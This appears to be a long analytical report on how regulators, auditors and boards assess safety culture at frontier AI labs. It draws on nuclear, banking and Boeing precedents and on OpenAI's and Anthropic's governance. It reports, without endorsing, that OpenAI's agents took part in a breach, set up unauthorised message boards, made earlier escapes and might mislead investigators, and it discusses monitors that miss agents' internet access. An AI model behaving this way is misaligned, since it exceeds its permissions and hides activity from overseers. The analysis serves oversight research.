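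Observation gives assessors evidence that does not depend on what employees choose to report. When it is the main method for a trait, the assessors plan to watch at least 25 activities in a week, using checklists of no more than 15 items. They might record whether anyone raised a concern about going ahead, or whether the group discussed when to abort. They can also count how often managers mention deadlines and how often they mention safety. People may behave better or avoid awkward topics while an assessor is watching, so a meeting with no dissent is ambiguous. An assessor at an AI lab could observe launch reviews in the same way, but major launches are rare, so most of the sample would have to come from smaller decisions, such as whether to restart an evaluation after an alarm.

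The NRC's assessors may also trace one event through interviews, documents and observation. They cannot generalise from a single case, and people's memories may have changed by the time they ask. But this method would suit some unresolved questions about OpenAI. An assessor who interviewed the staff on duty on 27 June and read their messages could find out whether anyone had wanted to stop the test.

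The NRC tells its assessors to disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to weak safety. The distinction is useful for AI labs too, because a team may be willing to stop a launch even if it is exhausted and annoyed with its managers, or may never have considered it even if it is cheerful.

The IAEA's *ISCA review mission* describes a gentler kind of review that the agency offers. A team with at least two safety culture experts spends two to three weeks with an organisation, using interviews, questionnaires, group discussions, documents and observation. The team meets senior managers throughout and tries to form an agreed view of the culture. The organisation has to ask for the review, so the results are likely to leave out plants whose managers don't want to know what it would find.

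The IAEA usually returns 18 to 24 months later to check on progress. A second visit can reveal as much as the first. Norway's rail administration worked hard to correct the weaknesses that an assessment found in 2010. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that a follow-up in 2011 found that the corrective measures had organisational shortcomings similar to those they were meant to fix.

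### How the Dutch central bank examines behaviour

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, examines behaviour at the top of financial institutions. DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* explains that poor results often come from risky or unethical behaviour, which the bank wants to detect early. Its methods resemble those of the nuclear assessors. *Measuring behaviour improves compliance and risk prevention* (Jans and de Jong, 2021) reports that Dutch financial supervisors combine interviews, observation, desk research and surveys, and check the results of each against the others.

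The supervisors look at how directors and executives make decisions together. *De Nederlandsche Bank*, a summary by the FRC, the British accounting regulator, describes groups that drift towards "consensus and optimism", fail to discuss important risks in enough detail, and give people the impression that dissent is unwelcome. Someone in the room could see whether anyone questioned a proposal before such a board approved it, while the minutes might record only the approval.

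The FRC adds that DNB spends less time on how culture develops lower in the organisation. A review like this could find that a board never challenges its chief executive, but it might miss a gap like the one at Boeing, which the panel discovered by talking to technicians and engineers.

The Dutch central bank (DNB) had carried out about 50 examinations of behaviour and culture by 2015. It has since examined 19 banks, in most cases because of a particular risk or concern, according to its *Moving from reflex to reflection*. Its findings therefore mostly describe banks that already worried their supervisor, and the average bank may be healthier. An AI regulator that investigated labs only after incidents would also get a sample skewed towards troubled labs.

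### What surveys measure and how fear distorts them

A survey can reach everyone in a company quickly, and it produces numbers an assessor can compare between teams or from year to year. If 90% of the research staff and 55% of the security staff say they would report a problem, the assessor knows where to start asking questions. But surveys are poor at explaining such a difference. The NRC also warns that statistics can influence managers strongly even when the survey behind them is flawed. It doesn't run its own surveys in these assessments, but it evaluates any the plant has run.

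Fear affects both who answers a survey and what they say. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees are afraid to raise safety concerns. If 40% of the frightened employees reply and 80% of the others do, the lab receives 160 + 480 = 640 answers. If half of the frightened employees who reply do not trust the promise of anonymity and claim to be comfortable, only 80 answers report a problem. The lab can then announce that 87.5% of respondents say they feel free to speak, although the true figure for its staff is 60%. If everyone who replied had been honest, the survey would still have shown 75%. Both survey results pass the 70% threshold that the Future of Life Institute suggests.

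The response rate helps protect readers against this. In the example, 360 people did not reply, so the share of staff who are afraid could be anywhere from 8%, if all of those people were comfortable, to 44%, if none were. A lab that publishes the 87.5% without the response rate hides how wide that range is.

Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in a small team. A survey that asks for a person's team and length of service can identify nearly everyone in a group of six. The NRC's assessors check whether the survey's introduction explained who would see the raw answers, and whether supervisors stayed in the room while people answered. They also ask employees what they thought of the survey and what managers did with the results. Employees have less reason to answer carefully if they saw nothing happen after the previous survey.

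Managers can coach employees before a survey or an interview without asking anyone to lie. They may remind a team that a bad score will bring extra work, or teach everyone safety vocabulary just before the assessors arrive. Assessors can make this harder by choosing people at short notice and comparing their answers with records.

Survey results may also not match other evidence. In the Norwegian rail assessment, questionnaires and interviews gave different results, and Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 survey on the Norwegian oil and gas installation Snorre Alpha with two investigations of a very serious incident there in 2004. The survey had given little warning of the problems the investigators found. This is a single case, and investigators look harder for faults when they know something went wrong. But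 it is a good reason not to treat a favourable score as proof that a workplace is safe.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The best-documented outside visit to a frontier lab followed the Hugging Face breach. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that also studies the risks of advanced AI, worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

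OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. This was longer than the single week mentioned in press coverage, though almost everything the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour.

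All other questions were out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, how far its security had failed, whether its own investigation and planned repairs were any good, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, but the private version had more than 100. The researchers could note where OpenAI had removed something important, and they stated that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This safeguard is valuable because readers can at least tell that something is missing. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed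 some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone as a result.

For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers wrote in their second draft report that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196, including some they had already seen. To check that this set was complete, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent and tried to find the transcript behind each one. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's much smaller first selection.

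METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers used one of those models to analyse them, even though it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for any data they wanted.

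The researchers made their most important disclosure about independence in a footnote. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

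This admission makes the report more useful, because readers know which way any bias is likely to run. They should give slightly less weight to the researchers' praise for OpenAI's openness, and slightly more to their criticisms. The footnote also shows that an assessor who refuses payment still depends on the company's goodwill if they hope to come back.

### What the visit showed about OpenAI's staff

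None of the seven questions was about what OpenAI's employees knew, said or decided. The agreed period included 27 June, when staff advised that the evaluation could continue, but the outside researchers had no mandate to ask who gave that advice or whether anyone disagreed. The outside researchers spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, mainly to understand the agents' behaviour and how the company had compiled the data. Those nine were working on the investigation, so they were not a representative sample of staff across levels and teams.

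The report still contains some evidence about culture. According to Wijk and colleagues, several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had one. If the researchers knew about this tendency at the time, that knowledge had not reached the leaders who needed it, which would support OpenAI's admission that its escalation was weak. But the researchers may have learned of it only while investigating in July. Asking each of them when they first heard of it would have settled this, and that is a question about staff rather than models.

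OpenAI's decision to invite the researchers back after they had pointed out gaps is moderate evidence of openness, since a company that wanted a flattering report could have ended the visit after two days. However, OpenAI had already announced its part in the breach and would have looked bad if the researchers had complained about missing data. The limits on scope are weaker evidence against openness, because a company facing possible legal action has good reason to keep outsiders away from questions about its conduct, even if that conduct was reasonable.

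The visitors found the nine researchers forthcoming and collaborative. This suggests that OpenAI's staff could talk freely about technical failures, at least with the company's approval. It isn't evidence that they could criticise a manager. Korbak's dismissal within two months of the visit may make staff more guarded with the next outside team.

### Wider and longer access

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered four companies and dealt mainly with the behaviour and reliability of their AI agents. Looking at several companies reduces the risk of judging the whole industry by its most publicised failure, and a lab that performs badly cannot claim that its problem is universal if the others do better. But a model's behaviour is indirect evidence about the people who trained it, because two labs may get similar results even if one listened to its safety staff and the other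 was lucky.

METR reached an agreement with Anthropic in September 2026, and OpenAI has promised to embed outside assessors. Who decides what the assessors may ask matters more for judging culture than how long these arrangements last. An assessor who can read a million transcripts will learn a lot about the model, but will learn little about the lab if they cannot interview the person who approved a test.

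Embedding assessors could fix the main weakness of the August visit, which was that the outsiders arrived after the decisions had been made. A permanent assessor could attend launch meetings and follow a warning from when it first appears. The assessor could also watch enough ordinary decisions to tell a habit from an exception, as the NRC tries to do with its 25 observations. OpenAI's promise remains a stated intention until assessors are working under published terms.

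Assessors who stay a long time may also start to see the lab as its staff do. They eat lunch with the people they are assessing and hear every day why the company has to hurry. After a year they may no longer notice an assumption that would have stood out in their first week. Rotating the assessors would help, as would publishing the terms they work under, so that outsiders could see whether the company could dismiss them.

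### A proposal to audit whole companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check labs' claims about safety and security. They argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one model can miss the danger the company poses. A lab's main product may be well protected while a riskier model is running internally. For example, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, six months after they published the proposal, was an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

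Under this proposal, auditors would examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Governance includes safety culture, who makes decisions, and how the company responds to incidents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that knowing how a company is run helps an auditor decide how far to trust everything else it provides. For instance, if staff mention in interviews that their team often cuts corners, the auditor should examine the team's documents more closely.

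The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about people and decisions | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
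| AAL-2 | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, interviews in several departments about practice and policy | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Interviews with all relevant staff, internal messages about safety, an assessment of safety culture | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Unannounced inspections and interviews at short notice, by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

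An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says and would seldom notice a gap between its documents and its practice. An AAL-2 auditor could find such gaps in the areas examined, but would still assume the company was not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor would probably detect most concealment, and an AAL-4 auditor would look for deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

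The August visit to OpenAI does not fit neatly into this scheme because it was an investigation of one incident. The researchers saw more raw data about that incident than a typical AAL-1 auditor would see about a model. But their access to people and decisions fell short of AAL-2, which would have required decision records and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams.

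The proposal reserves a full assessment of safety culture for AAL-3, which may not be feasible until 2027. Much of the difficulty of AAL-3 is technical, such as proving that a company has declared all its major training runs. But interviewing a random sample of staff needs no new technology, and the Boeing panel examined culture at a much larger company in about a year. A lab could therefore commission a culture assessment now, separately from the rest of AAL-3. The price isn't much of an obstacle either, since at the low end of the estimate, an AAL-2 audit would cost less than OpenAI's British subsidiary spent on its average employee in 2025.

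Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations, including METR, that could carry out these audits, so they have some interest in seeing the market grow. But they also recommend restrictions on auditors, who would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a lab. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

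### Voluntary access or compulsory investigation

Voluntary access is quick. METR's team was at OpenAI nine days after the company discovered its agents' part in the breach, whereas the Boeing panel first met almost four years after the second crash. An invitation can also produce better cooperation. OpenAI gave outsiders over a thousand unredacted transcripts while it was still running its own investigation. Its lawyers might have resisted if a regulator had demanded them. But some members of the Boeing panel felt that employees treated their interviews as an audit rather than a chance to collaborate, and interviewees asked them few questions.

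Expertise is another argument for voluntary access. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have enough technical skill, staff and flexibility to keep up with the labs. A company that expects fair treatment from competent researchers may show them problems that an inspector would not think to ask about.

The first argument for compulsory assessment is that some labs never invite assessors. If only the more open companies admit them, the public will learn mainly about the labs it has least reason to worry about. Invited assessors also have to negotiate their questions, and the footnote about judgement calls shows that wanting to be invited again can influence even a careful report. The NRC can choose whom to interview and publish unwelcome findings without worrying about losing access to the plant.

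A company can still influence a compulsory assessment, as the Boeing panel's non-disclosure agreements and the lawyers' briefing show, and compulsion can make managers concentrate on avoiding blame. But it can also give assessors control over what matters most for culture, such as whom they interview and which decisions they examine. A lab has much more reason to restrict questions about which manager ignored a warning than questions about how a model behaved, because it needs to know how the model behaved itself.

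Voluntary access is a reasonable way to study models and help a lab that wants to improve. After a serious incident, the case for a compulsory investigation of how staff and managers behaved is much stronger. Governments could still hire private experts to do the technical work, as long as the lab did not choose them or set the dates.

Such an investigation would have to protect the employees who spoke to its investigators. The NRC tells the people it interviews that nobody should threaten or punish them for taking part, and it can pursue a claim of retaliation as a separate allegation.

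## What reaches a board of directors and what does not

Most of what directors know about a test comes from a summary that several managers have shortened. The directors could usually arrange to question the engineer who ran the test, as an investigator with legal powers can.

### How bad news travels upward

Suppose an engineer finds, three weeks before a launch, that her lab's monitoring system misses 30% of attempts by the lab's agents to reach the internet. She thinks the launch should wait. The directors will see her finding only if it gets through four handovers.

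1. Engineer to team lead. She may say nothing if she is unsure of the result, or if a colleague who raised a similar problem got a reputation for being difficult. If she does speak, she may put it as a question and leave out her opinion about the launch.

2. Team lead to executive. The lead expects to close the gap within a fortnight and would rather report a problem together with its solution. He writes that monitoring has a coverage gap and that a fix is in progress. The figure of 30% has disappeared.

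3. Executive to chief executive. The executive has updates from twenty teams and half an hour to present them. She lists monitoring among the items to finish before launch. She is also responsible for the launch date, so a delay would count against her.

4. Chief executive to board. The chief executive chooses what the board will discuss in a meeting of a few hours, and lawyers check the papers. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can demand a Delaware company's minutes and board papers, which gives the lawyers a reason to remove alarming language. The directors read that safeguards are on track.

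The directors in this example don't know there was a decision to make, even though nobody has lied and the fix may arrive on time.

If bad news passes through four people and each passes on 70% of what they hear, the board receives about 24% of it. If each passes on 90%, the board receives 66%. For the board to receive 80%, each person would have to pass on almost 95%. These figures only illustrate how small losses compound. In a real company, people report a disaster more readily than a doubt, one frightened manager can block everything from a division, and some news reaches directors through lawyers or the press.

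Some filtering is necessary, because if a lab's staff notice 1,000 problems a year, even 24% of them would be far too many for a board that meets every month or two. Filtering fails when people drop a problem because it is awkward rather than minor, and ambiguous warnings are the easiest to drop.

A director who hears of no problems should therefore be only slightly reassured. On the figures above, the board has a 76% chance of hearing nothing about a serious problem that exists. If there is no problem, it is certain to hear nothing, assuming nobody raises false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.76, so a director who initially thought a serious problem was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 43% after hearing nothing.

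### Would a stricter board learn more?

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a more independent board may learn less from its chief executive. In their model, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. He knows more than they do, and he prefers some projects that shareholders would not choose. If he tells the directors more, they give him better advice, but they also have more reason to monitor him and are more likely to overrule him. That risk is greater with a more independent board, so he tells it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board, which overrules him less often but hears more from him.

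A chief executive who expected directors to cancel a launch over any doubt would have a reason to show them only finished test results.

The argument assumes that the chief executive controls what the board learns, values his own control and wants the board's advice. The first assumption matters most. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) summarises a later model, which predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage and less friendly ones where directors can easily get information. Directors who can talk to engineers themselves have less to lose if they offend the chief executive and he stops sharing information.

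Pay may also change the result. Adams and Ferreira (2009), in *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, found that a chief executive's ownership stake and his private benefits from the job have opposite effects on his willingness to share information. In a model by Chen, Guay and Lambert, shares in the company can motivate a manager to be open with a board that monitors him. This argument is weaker for an AI lab than for most companies, because shares reward a chief executive for revealing what would raise the company's value, and revealing a doubt about a risk that falls mostly on outsiders might lower it.

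*Are boards designed to fail?* (Boivie, Bednar and colleagues, 2016) is more pessimistic. It treats a board as a group that has to obtain, process and share information, and argues that the demands on each director, on the board and on the firm make effective monitoring implausible. In Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, co-author Ruth Aguilera blames the way companies set up boards and says that directors are not naturally "lazy, wicked or incompetent".

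Their argument assumes that directors are part-time, that the company is large and complicated, and that monitoring means keeping up with what managers do. All three assumptions hold at the leading labs. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's share prospectus, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year and a director works 250, the director works one hour for about every 42,000 hours the staff work.

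Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argue that a board can monitor an area well if at least one director is independent, has expertise in that area, and has enough time and motivation to monitor it. A board of distinguished people who each lack one of these four qualities may do worse.

Another reply is that directors do not need to follow everything. Boivie said in Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016) that a board's legal responsibilities are to hire and fire the chief executive, set his pay, approve or reject major strategic decisions and give advice. These are separate decisions that directors can prepare for. They can also prepare for a model release, which has a date and a file of test results. The argument is much weaker for culture, because boards rarely vote on it.

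### The legal minimum in Delaware

Anthropic's board and both of OpenAI's operate under Delaware law, which sets a low standard for oversight. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company that had broken rules on payments to doctors, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Later courts settled that directors fail in this duty if they make no real effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Directors who try in good faith but miss a disaster are not liable.

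*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a lawsuit against an inattentive board could still proceed under this duty. Three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the minutes showed no sign that they told the board. Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no regular board discussion of it, and no rule about which problems managers must report. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Nominally following government food rules was not enough, since those rules did not provide for oversight by the board.

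Two years later the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that before the 737 MAX crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach it. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

A board can satisfy these court judgments without knowing much about the company's culture. The courts ask whether a reporting channel exists and whether directors read what comes through it, but not whether an engineer would dare to use it. Boeing's directors set up a safety committee in 2019, but the expert panel still found a "disconnect" on safety culture four years later.

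In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings upward. But the duty is most effective when conduct is illegal, because courts are reluctant to punish directors for business risks that turn out badly. Many dangerous decisions at an AI lab would break no law. California's SB 53 probably narrows that gap by penalising breaches of a lab's own framework.

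### OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose this structure. The Foundation's board appoints and can remove the Group's directors. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance profit against a stated public purpose, but on safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

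The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the Group also gives the SSC the right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Group would need the SSC's approval to restart an internal evaluation, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

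The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He receives everything that board regularly receives, and anything else it receives about safety. This access is broad, but it depends on what executives tell the Group's directors, so if the chief executive leaves a warning out of the board papers, Kolter won't learn of it from them.

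The California agreement also requires the Group to give the Foundation access to employees when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The SSC could use this access to question the people who were on duty on 27 June. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has done so, or whether it heard about the agents' earlier escapes before July.

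Kolter has given the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. During the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he testified that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the committee had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but points out that the dates and reasons remain secret. Without the dates, a reader can't tell how long the delays lasted.

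The committee's weakness is its limited capacity. In November 2025 its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that relying on four volunteer directors without staff "would be a big failure mode". By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had still found no public sign of employees dedicated to overseeing the Group, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The Foundation may have oversight staff it has not announced, but OpenAI could easily announce them.

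The OpenAI Foundation strengthened the committee that month by appointing Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He has the expertise that Hambrick and colleagues look for. He also seems motivated, since he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He may be short of time, because he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is recused from matters involving OpenAI.

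Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board. His appointment appears to meet a condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, stay off the Group's board. Just before he joined, every Foundation director except Kolter sat on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The overlap lets the Foundation's directors hear what the Group's directors hear without a separate report, but it also means that most of them oversee decisions they helped to make. The newest directors to join both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

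### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has one board, with seven directors. In May 2026 The Information listed them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, the software executive Jay Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Only the Amodeis work at the company.

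The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body of up to five trustees who own no Anthropic shares. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as a trustee in October, leaving one seat empty (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust cannot appoint or remove one of those four without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Trust can therefore choose only three directors on its own. The seven founders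 hold 50.1% of the votes for the three seats the Trust does not elect, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times that the latest changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). The founders' votes may also protect safety work from impatient investors, but they would not protect it from the founders themselves, whom a trustee would most need to check.

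The Trust's formal right to information is narrow. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that trustees must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, and that Anthropic does not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. In practice they see more, because they advise executives and often attend board meetings, as Cory Weinberg of The Information reported, citing an unnamed source. A trustee at those meetings hears what the directors hear. If a trustee relied on directors for news instead, information from the engineer would go through five handovers, and if 70% survived each one, only 17% would reach the trustee. Trustees who learned of a serious lapse could not dismiss the chief executive, so they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

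The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported from the prospectus that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. It does not mention the committee having the power to halt a release, which the SSC has. Narasimhan knows from the drug industry how a regulated company handles safety data, but he also has a very large company to run.

### The parent companies of the other labs

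Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI belong to larger companies, whose directors also have to oversee search advertising, social networks or rockets. A warning from Google DeepMind has to pass through both the lab's chief executive and then Alphabet's before it reaches Alphabet's board, so there is at least one extra handover.

The directors of these companies also have less power over the people at the top. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, as Weinberg notes, and SpaceX, xAI's parent, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June. Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes. A director who pressed Zuckerberg or Musk too hard over a model could lose the seat at the next election. SpaceX also moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the *Caremark* line of cases does not bind its directors.

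Very little public evidence exists about what any of these boards hears about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's framework gives directors no power over deployment, which suggests that Meta's board may not receive formal requests to approve models.

### What boards see well

Directors can see clearly how a lab spends its money. They approve budgets and large contracts, and Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure had reached about $895 billion by the time of its November prospectus. A director can ask what share of the computing power goes to safety research and expect a number. OpenAI's directors could have checked in one meeting whether the superalignment team was getting the 20% of computing power it had been promised.

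Directors also see senior executives up close, which almost nobody else outside management does. Over a few years, a director learns whether the chief executive's forecasts come true, whether he volunteers bad news and how he reacts to hard questions. OpenAI's board relied heavily on this kind of knowledge when it removed Altman in 2023. Such knowledge is less useful for judging how a team lead treats an engineer, because executives tend to be most courteous to people who can fire them.

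Formal risk decisions leave a written record. If a release needs a committee's approval, the directors can read the test results, the safety staff's recommendation and any conditions, and compare them with those from the previous launch. The record will include less of the discussion before anyone wrote the recommendation, and a decision that nobody classed as a risk decision, such as continuing a test after an alarm, may leave no record.

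Boards learn about legal exposure fairly reliably, because company lawyers have to report major lawsuits and investigations, but often only after the damage is done. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, despite the company's resistance, so Meta's directors could have learned of the problem without hearing from an engineer.

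## What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula One race, when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, told him by video call. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) summarises this scene from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. On 21 November, the board agreed to take him back.

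The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outside directors and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Some have since given examples, many under oath.

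### Evidence from the Musk trial

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Testimony under oath is better evidence than an interview, partly because opposing lawyers can cross-examine the witness. But almost everyone who testified about the events of 2023 had an interest in how people understood them.

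| Witness | Position in November 2023 | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director | Defending her vote; she says Altman had tried to push her off the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Defending her vote |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist | Runs a rival company, but still owns OpenAI shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Runs a rival company; complained about Altman, then helped to restore him |
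| Rosie Campbell | Safety employee | Left after OpenAI dissolved her team; Musk's lawyers called her |
| Shivon Zilis | Former director | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Defendant; Musk wanted him removed |

Toner and McCauley made the same decision and both had a motive to defend it, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between strangers. Remarks that hurt a witness's own side deserve more weight. Campbell, for example, told the jury that Musk's company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

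Altman said little about the specific complaints. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that, when asked whether he always told the truth, he said there were surely times in his life when he had not. Courthouse News noted that OpenAI's lawyer skirted the 2023 dismissal when questioning him. This was reasonable, since Musk was not suing over the dismissal, but it leaves the directors' accounts more detailed than Altman's.

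The verdict in Musk's lawsuit does not help to choose between them. A nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that such a verdict concerns timing and leaves open whether the complaint was right. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or Altman had misled his directors.

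### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released it without telling the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley also said Altman had not informed the board. Zilis has close ties to Musk, but Toner and McCauley do not, so the claim that the board was not told is well supported.

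The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT is harder to interpret. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free research preview, and an executive who expected a modest experiment might honestly have thought the board did not need to hear about it. Toner's reaction is more informative. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for the Verge, reported that Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Toner had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him.

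In a 2024 interview, Toner had made the wider accusation that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). As one example, she said he had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said his ownership was a temporary legal arrangement from which he did not profit, and it later transferred control of the fund. This answers a suspicion that Altman was enriching himself, but not Toner's complaint, because directors have to know about a possible conflict of interest before they can decide that it is harmless.

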